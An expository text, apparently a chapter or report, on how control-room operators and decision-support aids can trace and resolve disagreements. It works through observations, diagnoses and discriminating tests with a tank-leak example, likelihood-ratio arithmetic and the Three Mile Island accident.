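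Starting in the middle, with the diagnosis, avoids most of this. If the diagnoses differ, the operator looks left, at the information. If they match, the operator looks right, at the goal and then the procedure. The tank case takes two comparisons. Strictly halving the table's eight rows would always take three, while checking them one by one can take seven. But halving is reliable only if the chains never rejoin after separating. With so few rows, the better reason to start with the diagnosis is that it summarizes everything to its left and influences everything to its right.

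Time pressure can change the level at which to compare diagnoses. In a major disturbance, Rasmussen and Goodstein propose first considering the overall consequences for safety and production, then whether other equipment could do the same job, and only then the root cause. An operator and an aid who disagree about which pipe has broken may agree that the plant is losing coolant too fast to keep running. They can shut the plant down and look for the broken pipe afterwards.

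### When there are no stages to compare

Experts often have no worked-out diagnosis to put in the table. An experienced operator may see the level fall and reach for the shutdown control because that is the usual response. This is a shortcut on the ladder from the alert, or from a familiar reading, directly to a procedure. The last consensus point is then the alert or the reading, and the "next activity" covers almost everything.

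The missing conclusions may still be recoverable. Naikar describes research in which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues conducted more than 150 interviews with experienced decision-makers, including fire commanders. The decision-makers usually recognised a situation as a familiar type, which brought to mind plausible goals, the cues that mattered, what to expect next and a typical response. Very few of their decisions came from comparing options. An operator who can't justify a shutdown can probably answer the question "What do you expect to find under the tank?" If the answer is "water", the operator has in effect diagnosed a leak and made a prediction that somebody can check.

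People asked for reasons after choosing may make up a diagnosis to fit the choice. A specific expectation gives some protection against this, because it can turn out to be false. Rasmussen and Goodstein went further and wanted displays to push experienced operators towards the full sequence, because no stock of quick responses covers every situation. Going through the full sequence takes extra time on the many occasions when the quick response would have been right.

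Some aids also lack stages, going from input to recommendation in one closed step. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, states that decision-makers can then usually only accept or reject the recommendation in full. Woods saw the same problem in the consultants of the 1980s.

An aid can work through every stage of the ladder and still act as a shortcut for its user. Cummings and Guerlain considered such a program, which would recommend the best three missiles for a new target. The controller would skip most of the stages, and the recommendation would not reflect anything only the controller knew, such as that another target was likely to appear soon or that one missile's communications were failing. Cummings and Guerlain were happy to automate the search for candidates with enough fuel and the right warhead, which is laborious when up to 128 missiles may be in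 the air. They wanted far less automation in the choice among those candidates, where the controller's own knowledge mattered.

Disputes are easier to resolve if designers have the aid state a diagnosis and a goal before it recommends a plan. A language model will list both on request, but they may not be what produced its recommendation. For example, a model might recommend keeping a machine running and give a faulty sensor as the reason for the alarm. A rough test is to tell the model that the sensor works. If it still recommends keeping the machine running, the faulty sensor was not the deciding reason, and the operator should look elsewhere for the source of the disagreement.

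### The same plan for different reasons

An operator normally looks for a divergence only when the aid's plan conflicts with their own. But both plans may be to shut down the plant, the operator's because of a leak and the aid's because the level sensor has failed and the plant shouldn't run without a reading. After the shutdown, the operator would send someone to isolate the pipe, while the aid would recommend replacing the sensor. If the operator takes the matching plan as confirmation of the leak, nobody will check the sensor.

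Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, sort such cases by whether the parties' reasoning is similar and whether their conclusions match. They tested the scheme on content moderation by having five copies of one language model, each told to take a different perspective, decide whether to keep or remove 600 posts from a hate-speech collection. They then looked at how much human annotators had disagreed about the same posts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

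| Models' reasoning | Models' decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 118 | .35 |
| Similar | Same | 24 | .64 |
| Different | Different | 382 | .75 |
| Similar | Different | 76 | .78 |

Humans disagreed least about posts on which the models had reached the same decision for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak see this combination as a sign of a robust decision, which is plausible for moderation, since a post can be both threatening and illegal. But "leak" and "faulty sensor" are competing diagnoses of the same falling reading, and if only one is true, whoever made the other diagnosis reached the right plan by luck. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics* recommends showing users how an aid reached its output even when they expected that output, because this can reduce overconfidence. An operator can't examine every agreement this way, but comparing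 diagnoses is worthwhile when they would lead to different follow-up work.

Wawer and Chudziak also suggest that when decisions differ, similar reasoning points to a conflict of values, which a person should resolve, whereas different reasoning calls for more context. On the ladder, that would mean looking at the goal in the first case and at the information or diagnosis in the second. The data give this reasonable first guess little support, because human disagreement was almost the same in both groups (.78 and .75). Their measure of similarity also compares whole explanations as text, so two explanations that differ in a single crucial word might count as nearly identical.

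### More than one divergence

Inspecting the tank to find out whether the sensor is faulty may not end the dispute. Suppose the operator is asked whether they would run the plant if they knew the sensor was faulty, and answers, "No, not without a second gauge." The operator and the aid then also disagree about what the plant may safely do, which an inspection can't resolve.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, developed a method for tracing disputes to particular premises. They applied it to opinions about the risks of AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. A group of language models broke each opinion into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. For pairs of guests with opposing views, the models identified premises that couldn't both be true, then judged whether each conflict would disappear if another were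 settled (a derivative divergence) or stood independently (a root).

One example compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Their consensus point was that AI would eliminate jobs. The models identified four roots of their disagreement. Two were causal questions about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the labour market would correct itself without deliberate policy. The other two were whether the transition was desirable on balance and whether it called for urgent action. Evidence could help with the causal questions, but the two men could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the other two.

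Conflicting pairs of arguments often had more than one root. In the debate on whether AI threatens human survival, the models found 12,761 roots in 7,477 conflicting pairs, or about 1.7 per pair. The debates on employment and on human relationships averaged about 1.4. Settling one root would therefore often have left some disagreement. After settling a divergence, the operator should work out both plans again and compare their later stages.

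The guests also tended to disagree about things other than those they discussed most. In the debate on human survival, current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, while forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the roots. Across all topics, the guests left 42.5% of their evaluations unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual premises. If operators are like the guests in this respect, they will list the readings but leave out the goal, so it's worth asking for the goal directly.

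These counts depend on the language models, which supplied the unstated premises and determined which conflicts would dissolve. Nobody asked the guests. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers. An operator is better placed because they can see whether the disagreement remains after someone has inspected the tank.

### Which difference to check first

With several divergences and little time, it is tempting to begin with the widest one. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, show why this can be a mistake. They consider an AI that rates every factor relevant to a decision, and a human expert who has time to rate only a few. For a single factor, under a linear model, the value of asking the expert is

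R = β² × Var(H⊥)

Here H⊥ is the part of the expert's rating that the AI's ratings can't predict, Var is its variance, and β measures how strongly that part is related to the outcome. R is the resulting reduction in the average squared error of the prediction.

Suppose that on one factor the expert always gives three points more than the AI. The gap is large, but anyone who knows about it can predict the expert's rating exactly, so the variance is zero and asking about the factor doesn't reduce the error. On another factor the average gap is zero, but the expert's ratings scatter around the predicted value with a variance of 1, and β is 0.5. Asking about that factor reduces the squared error by 0.25.

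Tan and colleagues tried the formula on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the AI's ratings of ten aspects of each paper to predict the reviewers' average score. With GPT-5-mini, one of the models, the average error was about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale using the AI's ratings alone, and 0.48 using human ratings of all ten aspects. Adding human ratings of just three aspects to the AI's ratings also reduced the error to 0.48.

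An aspect is worth checking when it matters and its value is still uncertain. With a budget of two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted gap between AI and human gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the formula did. Choosing at random, with a budget of two or three, was 0.08 to 0.17 points worse than the better rules, so choosing by gap size was little better than chance. Ranking by importance alone did no better, and was significantly worse than random choice in 11 of 18 comparisons.

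Tan and colleagues treated the human ratings in this test, which a language model had extracted from existing reviews, as the truth. The operator's view can't be treated that way in a dispute, but the same reasoning applies if the result of a check replaces the expert's rating. Suppose the operator also expects a shutdown to last a day, while the aid estimates a week. This difference doesn't matter if both parties would shut down for a leak and keep running with a faulty sensor whichever estimate is right, so looking under the tank comes first. The length of the shutdown becomes important only if the diagnosis remains uncertain and the operator has to weigh shutting down for a faulty sensor against running with a leak.

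The formula can miss rare problems. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human ratings of that aspect hardly varied and the formula never selected it. In a plant's records, a dangerous but very rare condition would look equally uninformative. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which factors a person must always check, whatever the formula selects. In their data, always checking ethics added one question per paper and changed the average error by no more than 0.0071 points.

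## When they disagree about the observations

In the tank example, the operator and the aid started from the same falling level reading. In other disputes, they start from different observations. The reasoning on both sides may then be sound, and arguing about the diagnosis won't settle the dispute until they compare those observations.

### Four ways to differ

An operator and an aid can differ over an observation in four ways, each with its own remedy.

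| Situation | At the tank | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party has the observation | The operator has seen water on the floor, where there is no sensor | Pass it on |
| Both have it, but one distrusts it | The aid has rejected the level reading as faulty | Test the sensor |
| Both have access to it, but one has overlooked it | The operator has missed a log entry that the sensor stuck last week | Point it out |
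| Both accept it but describe it differently | A level of 1.2 metres is "low" to the operator and "normal" to the aid | Exchange the number and the meaning of the word |

Sheridan noted that the operator and the aid can each have measurements that the other lacks. The aid therefore needs a way to receive what the operator has seen, because adding displays helps only the operator.

The aid's recommendation alone doesn't show whether the aid had a disputed reading or how it used it. The aid may recommend keeping the plant running because it never received the reading, rejected it, or gave it little weight. Similarly, an operator who doesn't mention a gauge may distrust it or may not have looked at it. Gauges are easy to overlook in a large plant. Thomas, Boring and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* that an operator trying to spot a failing sensor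 has to scan thousands of readings and compare them with a mental model of the process. For each disputed reading, it helps to establish separately whether the operator and the aid each had it and whether each used it.

### What the aid has to show

Emergency dispatchers who disagree with a black-box system for detecting cardiac arrests face the accept-or-reject choice that Woods described. *To explain or not to explain?* argues that such a system doesn't really support decisions. A list of the system's inputs wouldn't explain its reasoning, but it would show a dispatcher whether the system had registered a particular detail of the call.

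In a dispute about observations, the aid should show the inputs it used, the source and age of each, any values that were missing or that it assumed, and the inputs that would change its advice if they were different. At the tank, the display might look like this:

| Input | Value used | Source | Age | Would another value reverse "run on"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | Down 10 cm in 5 minutes | Level sensor (rejected as faulty) | 2 seconds | No |
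| Inflow and outflow | Equal | Flow meters | 2 seconds | Yes, if outflow were higher |
| Floor under the tank | Dry | Assumed, no sensor | None | Yes, if wet |
| Maintenance in progress | None | Work-permit list | 7 hours | Yes, if someone had opened a drain |

An operator who has seen water can go straight to the third row. Without the word "assumed", "dry" would look like the result of an inspection, and the operator might doubt what they saw. A blank can mislead in the same way if the program treats missing information as a normal value.

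An observation's age matters most when the plant is changing. If the level really is falling by 2 cm a minute, a ten-minute-old reading is 20 cm too high. A phone call to the crew is a better way to check whether maintenance is under way than the seven-hour-old permit list. The source column can also show that two apparently separate inputs come from one instrument and should count as one piece of evidence.

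In a real control room, the full list could run to hundreds of rows, so it makes sense to put the assumed values and those that could reverse the advice at the top and let the operator open the rest if necessary.

### Entering facts that no sensor measures

The operator needs to be able to correct the third and fourth rows. An entry such as "water under the tank, seen at 10:42" should have a source and a time like any other input. The aid should then recalculate its advice, which it can't do from a free-text note that only people read. If the advice changes to a shutdown, the missing observation explained the dispute. If it doesn't, either the operator and the aid also differ at a later stage or the aid can't use that kind of fact, and the display should show which.

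Operators should enter what they observed, not what they concluded from it. If an operator enters "leak" instead of "water on the floor", the aid may recommend a shutdown merely because the operator supplied the diagnosis, even though the water might have come from a cleaner's bucket. The operator and the aid would then agree, but their agreement would add no evidence of a leak.

Maintenance can cause an aid to flag normal readings or miss faulty ones. Some aids learn from past data how a plant's readings usually vary together. Thomas and colleagues warn that servicing equipment or reconfiguring a system can change those relationships, so the aid has to relearn them. If a sensor is already faulty when this happens, the aid learns to treat its faulty readings as normal. Thomas and colleagues suggest using information about current maintenance to tell operators when a false alarm is more likely.

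Their prototype, a computerised operator support system (COSS) for nuclear control rooms, has one way to record such work. When a pump is out of service, a symbol on the piping diagram can show that someone has locked and tagged its breaker to prevent a restart, and clicking the symbol opens the details. The prototype also has a "Disregard" button for dismissing a warning and a reset button for clearing it, but after a reset the same trend may trigger the warning again. Neither button records the operator's reason. An operator who dismisses a warning because of something the maintenance crew said would still need to enter that information somewhere the program could use it.

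### Testing a doubtful reading

When a reading is in doubt, the simplest test is to compare it with readings from other sensors that measure the same thing. If two level gauges disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If there are three and only one disagrees, it is probably the faulty one. But the other two can both be wrong if they share a weakness, such as a power supply or a calibration error. Three displays fed by one sensor provide no redundancy.

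A physical balance can test a reading even when there is only one gauge. The water in a tank can change only by the difference between what enters and what leaves. Suppose the tank has an area of 2 square metres, the level reading falls 10 cm in 5 minutes, and the meters show equal inflow and outflow. The apparent loss is

2 m² × 0.10 m = 0.2 m³ = 200 litres, and 200 litres / 5 minutes = 40 litres a minute

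If the flow meters are right, either 40 litres a minute are leaving by a route without a meter or the level reading is false. A leak would have released about 200 litres of water, which people would probably notice on a floor but could easily miss in a drain.

The flow meters may be wrong. Suppose each is accurate to within 1%. With 2,000 litres a minute passing through the tank, each could be off by about 20 litres a minute, so the real flows could differ by 40 even when the readings are equal. At 300 litres a minute, meter error could explain a difference of only about 6, and the missing 40 would need another explanation. The level measurement also adds error. If each of the two level readings could be 1 cm out, the apparent loss is between 32 and 48 litres a minute. An imbalance is informative only when it is larger than the instruments' combined error, so an aid that reports an imbalance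 should also report that error.

### Sensor checks in nuclear prototypes

The COSS prototype runs in a simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory and covers the system that regulates the amount and chemistry of a reactor's coolant. Its design follows the sequence that control-room crews normally use. They detect a symptom, validate it by establishing that it comes from a real plant fault and not a failed sensor, and only then diagnose the fault.

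For validation, Thomas and colleagues chose a program called AFTR-MSET, which compares current readings with a learned pattern of how the readings normally vary together. When a set of readings doesn't fit, the program searches for the combination of sensor errors that would best explain the mismatch and treats those sensors as suspect. They chose it mainly because other algorithms often gave false alarms, particularly when a plant was changing or had moved outside the conditions in the training data. Earlier tests had used simulations of individual components, including a heat exchanger.

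A second program, PRODIAG, looks for equipment faults by checking whether mass, energy and momentum balance. It treats each component as a source or sink of these quantities, and uses whether readings are rising, falling or steady, not their exact values. At the tank, steady flows and a falling level would suggest a loss of mass. That conclusion depends on the level sensor having passed validation.

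A real leak also breaks the normal pattern, so the validation program might mistake it for a sensor failure. Thomas and colleagues propose counting the sensors that appear to have failed. Sensor failures are rare and mostly unrelated, so one odd reading suggests a bad sensor, whereas many at once suggest a fault in the equipment. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that three particular sensors fail independently on the same day is one in a billion. This reasoning fails if the sensors share a cause of failure, such as a power supply, and it offers little help at a tank with a single level gauge.

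The prototype shows uncertainty in a reading as a blue band around its trend line. The band widens as one sensor drifts away from the others on the same component. From the band, the operator can see that the sensors disagree but not which one to believe. The design team considered letting operators exclude a sensor or having the sensors vote, but noted that this could complicate the display.

One demonstration resembles the tank case. A simulated leak lowers the level in a coolant tank, and the prototype reports a loss of coolant before the level reaches its warning point. The screen shows a progress bar while the program validates and diagnoses the fault, then gives a 99.9% probability of a leak in one loop of pipework and a loss of 223 gallons (about 840 litres) a minute. Under the existing procedure, operators must shut the reactor down if a leak exceeds the supply of make-up water, because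 they are unlikely to locate and isolate it in time.

However, this version only imitated validation and diagnosis. The program received the identity of each fault from the simulator that introduced it, so the 99.9% is not evidence that the method can tell a leak from a bad sensor. The demonstration is better evidence of what an operator could see during validation than of how well validation works. *The Initial Development of a Computerized Operator Support System* (Lew, Boring and colleagues, 2014) still described thorough testing with operators as future work.

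### Asking the operator to look again

An aid can also prompt the operator to reconsider their own data. *Physician-Machine Interaction in the Decision Making Process* (2020) proposes that physicians first decide unaided and then enter their decision into the program. If the program reaches a different decision, it tries to reach a common one with the physician, or at least gets them to reconsider the input values that conflict with their own decision.

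*Framework for Interaction Between Expert Users and Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by Goldberg, Galitsky and Weisburd, sets out the steps. The user enters each value with a range of possible error, then a decision, then the values that mattered most to it. The program varies those values within their ranges to test whether its answer changes. If it does, the program asks the user to check the values responsible, starting with the smallest set that changes the answer. It withholds its answer at this stage so that the user won't simply adopt it. After at most three rounds, it reveals its answer and the inputs that account for any remaining disagreement.

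In their example, a hiker thinks she saw a wolf. She enters a length of 110 cm (between 90 and 130), a speed of 60 km/h (between 45 and 75), and a long tail pointing down, though it might have been horizontal. The program also classifies the animal as a wolf, but would classify it as a dog if the tail were horizontal. When asked about the tail, she changes its direction to horizontal and its length to average, but still believes the animal was a wolf. The program now classifies it as a dog. Changing the tail back to "down" doesn't alter this, but also lowering the speed to 45 km/h changes the classification back to wolf. An aid that varied only one input at a time could miss such a combination.

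The program's questions are somewhat one-sided. During a disagreement, it asks about values the user gave as reasons for their own decision, so an error in a value that favours the program's answer may go unnoticed. Once the program has revealed its answer, the user can compensate by changing any input and watching the result. At the tank, an operator should check the flow meters as carefully as the aid checks the level sensor.

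Goldberg and colleagues had used some of these features in Dinar-2, a program for emergency calls about seriously ill children in the Yekaterinburg region of Russia. Reporting doctors tended to overstate or understate the severity of a child's condition. The program therefore gave each subjective input a range and checked whether its diagnosis still matched the physician's when the inputs varied within those ranges. In 2017 it assisted with 537 cases, and in 131 of them remote advice was enough and no air ambulance was needed. These cases weren't compared with similar calls handled without the program, so the figures don't show how much the checks contributed.

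Goldberg and Sluchak (2024), in *Formalization of Dialogue in the Decision Support System of Dr. Watson Type*, separate three kinds of question: those about evidence the user has overlooked, evidence nobody has collected and evidence that may be wrong. In their example, a user with sneezing, slight aches and a small headache diagnoses an allergy. The program points out that aches and a headache don't occur together in an airborne allergy, though either can occur alone, and the user changes the diagnosis to a cold. The program then asks about missing facts that could change the diagnosis again, such as a high fever. The user reports 37.8°C, which isn't high enough. Finally, the program looks for measurements so close to a boundary that a small error would matter, and asks for the temperature again. The second reading is 38.0°C, and the user begins to consider flu.

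*Correcting User Decisions Based on Incorrect Machine Learning Decisions* (Goldberg, Salnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports a related test of the decide-first order, without any questions about inputs. Students named the artist in a ten-second song clip, then heard the clip again with a machine's answer. With a machine that was right two-thirds of the time, their average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.1%, even though they had started out more accurate than the machine. But no comparison group heard the clip twice without the machine's answer, so the second hearing may explain part of the gain. Among students who had started well ahead of the machine, accuracy fell slightly, from 94.7% to 92.3%.

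### The same reading in different words

When the operator and the aid use different labels for the same measurement, exchanging the number is enough unless the labels feed into rules. Sheridan distinguished uncertainty about what is true from uncertainty about what a word covers. He represented the second with fuzzy sets, which grade how well a word fits each value on a scale from 0 to 1. For a level of 1.2 metres, the grade for "low" might be 0.8 for the operator and 0.2 for the aid, even though the measurement itself is not in dispute.

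Suppose both also follow the rule "if the level is low and falling fast, shut down", and both grade "falling fast" at 0.9. In the usual method, two conditions joined by "and" get the smaller of their two grades. The rule therefore applies with a strength of 0.8 for the operator and only 0.2 for the aid, so they reach different conclusions from the same reading and the same rule.

Probabilities can hide such a difference too. If the operator and the aid both put the chance of a "small" leak at 70%, they seem to agree, but "small" may mean less than 10 litres a minute for one and less than 100 for the other. Sheridan raised the problem of comparing two parties who differ in both their expectations and their word meanings, but did not solve it. As a practical check, he suggested having the computer work out what the operator's rules imply for every possible state and display the result. The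 operator can then see how the computer has interpreted the rules and add to them where its conclusions are weak.

People seem to do better when they define their terms after looking at real cases. In the circuit experiment that Sheridan described, programs built from people's rules worked better when the people had watched the circuit and written their rules before deciding exactly what "low" and "high" meant. The finding is tentative because the experiment had only five participants.

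In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish more broadly between divergence, where two parties judge the same question differently, and misalignment, where they represent it differently. Divergence is easy to measure. If the operator puts the probability of a leak at 80% and the aid puts it at 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Misalignment can exist without any gap, as when early Earth-centred and Sun-centred models of the universe predicted similar positions for the planets.

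People also tend not to notice when they mean different things by the same word. Oktar and colleagues cite research on common words for animals and politicians, which estimated that each concept has 10 to 30 variants in the population and found that people wrongly believed others shared theirs. That evidence concerns people, but operators may well make the same assumption about an aid that uses familiar words.

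Sharing data usually narrows a disagreement, but when the parties interpret the data differently, it can leave both more confident. For example, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre and those who put the Sun there all saw that the stars looked the same size all year. The first group took this as confirmation that the stars were always equally distant, while the second took it as confirmation that the stars were too far away for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference.

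If the aid's model assumes that water leaking from the tank collects on the floor, a dry floor supports its diagnosis of a faulty sensor. But an operator who knows that leaks run into a covered drain would expect a dry floor even if the tank were leaking. A single exchange about the floor might not reveal this difference. Oktar and colleagues suggest sampling an adviser's answers across a range of inputs. The operator could ask for the aid's diagnosis with a wet floor, with a dry floor, and with a dry floor and a full drain. If the diagnosis changes with the floor but not with the drain, the aid's model probably leaves out the drain.

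## When they disagree about the diagnosis

After exchanging observations, the operator and the aid may still diagnose the problem differently. At the tank, both accept that the level reading is falling while inflow and outflow match. The operator puts the probability of a leak at 70%, while the aid puts it at 20%, with the remaining 80% on a faulty sensor. Reviewing the readings again won't bring their estimates closer, because either fault would explain them all. They need a discriminating test, an observation whose likely result differs between the two diagnoses.

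### Finding a discriminating test

The operator first states both diagnoses precisely enough to predict something. "The tank is leaking into the sump" (the pit that collects water from the floor drains) predicts more than "we have a leak". The operator then lists findings, including some that nobody has checked yet, and estimates how often each would occur under either diagnosis. Maintenance records may supply these frequencies; otherwise the operator has to judge them.

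| Finding | If the tank is leaking | If the level sensor is faulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reading falls | Expected | Expected | Observed |
| Inflow and outflow match | Expected | Expected | Observed |
| Air near the tank is damp | 60% of cases | 40% of cases | Unknown |
| Water is visible on the floor | 50% of cases | 1% of cases | Unknown |
| Sump alarm sounds | 90% of cases | 5% of cases | Unknown |

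Tests on the sensor itself, such as comparing it with a second gauge, belong on the same list.

Sometimes a finding fits neither diagnosis. Suppose one diagnosis is a leaking tank, the other is a bad level sensor, and the position light for the tank's drain valve shows "open". Neither fault would cause that. Someone may have left the drain open, in which case the operator and the aid are both wrong. An open drain might fill the sump just as a leak would, so a sump alarm would count heavily against the sensor diagnosis but wouldn't change the odds between a leak and an open drain. To tell those two apart, someone would have to look at the valve.

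### What each result would do

The strength of a test result is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if there is a leak divided by its probability if the sensor is faulty. Multiplying the old odds of a leak by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For an alarm, the ratio is .90/.05 = 18. For silence, it is .10/.95, or about 0.105, so silence divides the odds by 9.5. The operator's 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, which an alarm raises to 42, a probability of about 98%. The aid's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, which an alarm raises to 4.5, a probability of about 82%. The table gives the same calculation for the other results.

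| Test and result | Likelihood ratio | Operator's probability of a leak | Aid's probability of a leak | Do they favour the same diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sump alarm sounds | 18 | 98% | 82% | Yes, a leak |
| Sump alarm stays silent | 0.105 | 20% | 3% | Yes, the sensor |
| Air is damp | 1.5 | 78% | 27% | No |
| Air is dry | 0.67 | 61% | 14% | No |
| Water on the floor | 50 | 99% | 93% | Yes, a leak |
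| Floor is dry | 0.51 | 54% | 11% | No |

Checking the sump brings the operator and the aid to the same diagnosis whatever the result, even though they started far apart. Neither result of the humidity test does this. Looking at the floor ends the dispute only if there is water. Half of all leaks leave the floor dry, so a dry floor still leaves the operator slightly in favour of a leak.

After the sump alarm test, the operator and the aid still disagree about the probability of a leak, because the operator's odds remain 9.3 times the aid's. But they can now agree on whether to shut down. Suppose both would shut down once the probability passes a certain threshold, which depends on how harmful a missed leak would be compared with an unnecessary shutdown. Before the test, they disagree about shutting down only if that threshold lies between 20% and 70%. An alarm puts both probabilities above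 70%, and silence puts both below 20%, so either result settles the dispute.

A test is certain to bring the two parties to the same decision if each possible result changes the odds by more than the factor by which their odds differ. Here that factor is 9.3, and the test qualifies because the alarm multiplies the odds by 18 and silence divides them by 9.5. A weaker test can be enough if the threshold is known. If it is 50%, a positive result has to multiply the odds by more than 4 to persuade the aid, and a negative result has to divide them by more than 2.33 to persuade the operator.

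The calculation assumes that both parties accept the same percentages for the test. If the aid's records show that floor washing sets off the alarm in 45% of sensor-fault cases, an alarm has a ratio of only 2 for the aid, which then puts the probability of a leak at only 33%. The operator and the aid should compare these percentages before anyone checks the alarm, because afterwards a person can too easily find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result. As Sheridan pointed out, no test can help if the aid gives a leak a probability of zero.

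### Cost and delay

A more informative test may take too long. Suppose the alarm sounds once the sump holds 200 litres. A leak of 40 litres a minute would take five minutes to set it off, so silence during the first minute is almost no evidence against a leak. Measuring the level by hand might be right 99% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 99 in either direction, but if it takes twenty minutes, a real leak will have drained 800 litres by then. The sump alarm is accurate enough to settle the disagreement, and would do so after a loss of only 200 litres.

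Looking at the floor takes a minute, so it can still be worth doing first. By the operator's estimates, the chance of finding water is .7 × .5 + .3 × .01, or about 35%, compared with about 11% by the aid's. If there is no water, the operator has lost only that minute and can wait for the sump.

Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence if their errors are unrelated. Four independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiply the odds by about 5, enough to raise the probability of the aid's diagnosis above 50%. Measuring the humidity four times wouldn't have the same effect, because the same damp air would produce all four results. The sump alarm also adds less evidence if it shares wiring with the level sensor.

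### Fixation

People often choose tests less carefully than this. Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, define confirmation bias as the tendency to seek evidence that supports a diagnosis instead of trying to disprove it. Premature closure means settling on one diagnosis without considering alternatives or returning to the question later. They cite earlier research that lists both among the most frequent contributors to diagnostic error in medicine.

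Both habits can develop from the pattern recognition that experienced people rely on, which usually works well because most faults are of a few common kinds. In one study that Wolf and colleagues describe, emergency physicians made 77% of their tentative diagnoses during or before the first encounter with the patient. The diagnosis then guides the search for evidence. Someone who suspects a leak looks for signs of a leak, and may not ask whether a faulty sensor would cause the same signs.

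Suppose the operator reads the level three more times, finds it lower each time, and doubles the odds of a leak after every reading. The operator is now 95% sure, though the extra readings add no new evidence. If the sump alarm then stays silent, the operator's probability falls to 66%, when it should have fallen to 20%. The operator still wants to shut down, so the dispute continues after a test that should have ended it.

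The most noticeable symptom can also be misleading. Mandelli and Wang (2026) note in *Integrating Data and Causal Reasoning to Automate Root Cause Analysis* that equipment failures cascade, so later effects are often more conspicuous than the fault that started them. Investigators who concentrate on the latest alarm or the worst damage may document a symptom and not examine its cause. Others stop as soon as they find a plausible immediate cause.

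A simple precaution is to look for something the other diagnosis predicts but one's own does not. The operator at the tank would wait to see whether the sump alarm stays silent.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

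Pressure kept falling, and about two minutes into the accident the emergency pumps automatically began injecting water. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. They concluded that the system had plenty of water and might overfill. Within a few minutes they turned off one pump and cut back the other.

The automatic system acted without the operators' approval and gave no diagnosis, so it wasn't a decision aid. However, injecting water made sense only if the reactor was losing it, so its action in effect contradicted the operators' judgment that there was too much.

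The rising level was consistent with both diagnoses. The open valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As pressure dropped, water boiled elsewhere in the system and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the level could rise while the reactor was losing coolant. The falling pressure was much better evidence of a leak, because an overfilled system would not explain it. About ten minutes into the accident, an alarm also signalled high water in the building's sump.

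The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through it and through the system that normally draws water off from the reactor. The official inquiry concluded that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the valve had closed, if the operators had realised it was open and closed the backup valve, or if they had left the emergency pumps running. They could have kept the pumps running even without knowing where the water was going.

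The evidence was harder to interpret at the time than it is in retrospect. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system. No display showed them the two diagnoses side by side, with the readings that each could not explain.

### What the aid has to supply

To help with a disputed diagnosis, an aid should show which alternatives it considered, the evidence for and against each, its confidence in them, and the kinds of cases it can handle. At the tank, it might display this:

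| Diagnosis | Probability | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty level sensor | 80% | This sensor has failed twice this year | Earlier failures made the reading jump, but it is now falling smoothly |
| Leak | 20% | The reading is falling smoothly | An inspection last month found no corrosion |
| Any other cause | Not considered | None | None |

The operator can now challenge a particular item. For instance, if a technician replaced the sensor after its second failure, the main evidence for the aid's diagnosis is much weaker. The last row matters because the percentages add up to 100 without including an open drain, so the 80% means "80% if it is one of these two". The display should also state the limits of the aid's training data, such as that it contained no leak smaller than 50 litres a minute.

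*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, by Cho and Lee (2026), describes a control-room display with several of these features. Cho and Lee used Rasmussen's decision ladder to work out what operators need to know before they choose a procedure for an abnormal event. The display shows the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel. Operators can select it to see other candidates, each with a confidence level, and switch to one of them. A diagram of the plant marks in red, orange and yellow the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. Another panel shows whether each condition for entering the matching procedure is true or false, with a warning if an instrument appears faulty. The display also shows the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically.

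The true-or-false list is particularly useful in a dispute, because a condition marked "false" is evidence against the aid's own diagnosis. The alternative candidates should be more prominent, since an operator who never selects the yellow panel won't see when the second candidate is almost as likely as the first. Cho and Lee acknowledge that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data, and that differences between a simulator and the real plant can make them less accurate. Yet the seven kinds of information on the display don't include a warning that the current event may be of an unfamiliar type. The display's effect on operators' decisions is still unknown, but Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and test it with operators.

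Mandelli and Wang's program, DACKAR, helps engineers at nuclear plants find the cause of an equipment failure after the event, when there is more time, and makes close calls between diagnoses harder to miss. It scores rival hypotheses in parallel. The analyst must address each of twelve categories of cause, from worn parts to weak management, or record why it doesn't apply. If the two best hypotheses score within 0.05 of each other, the analyst must investigate further before recording a main finding. The program also shows a separate flag when records significantly conflict with the leading hypothesis.

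The program also subtracts points for contrary evidence. Its score for documents is

0.30 × prior + 0.55 × support × authority + 0.15 × context − 0.45 × contradiction

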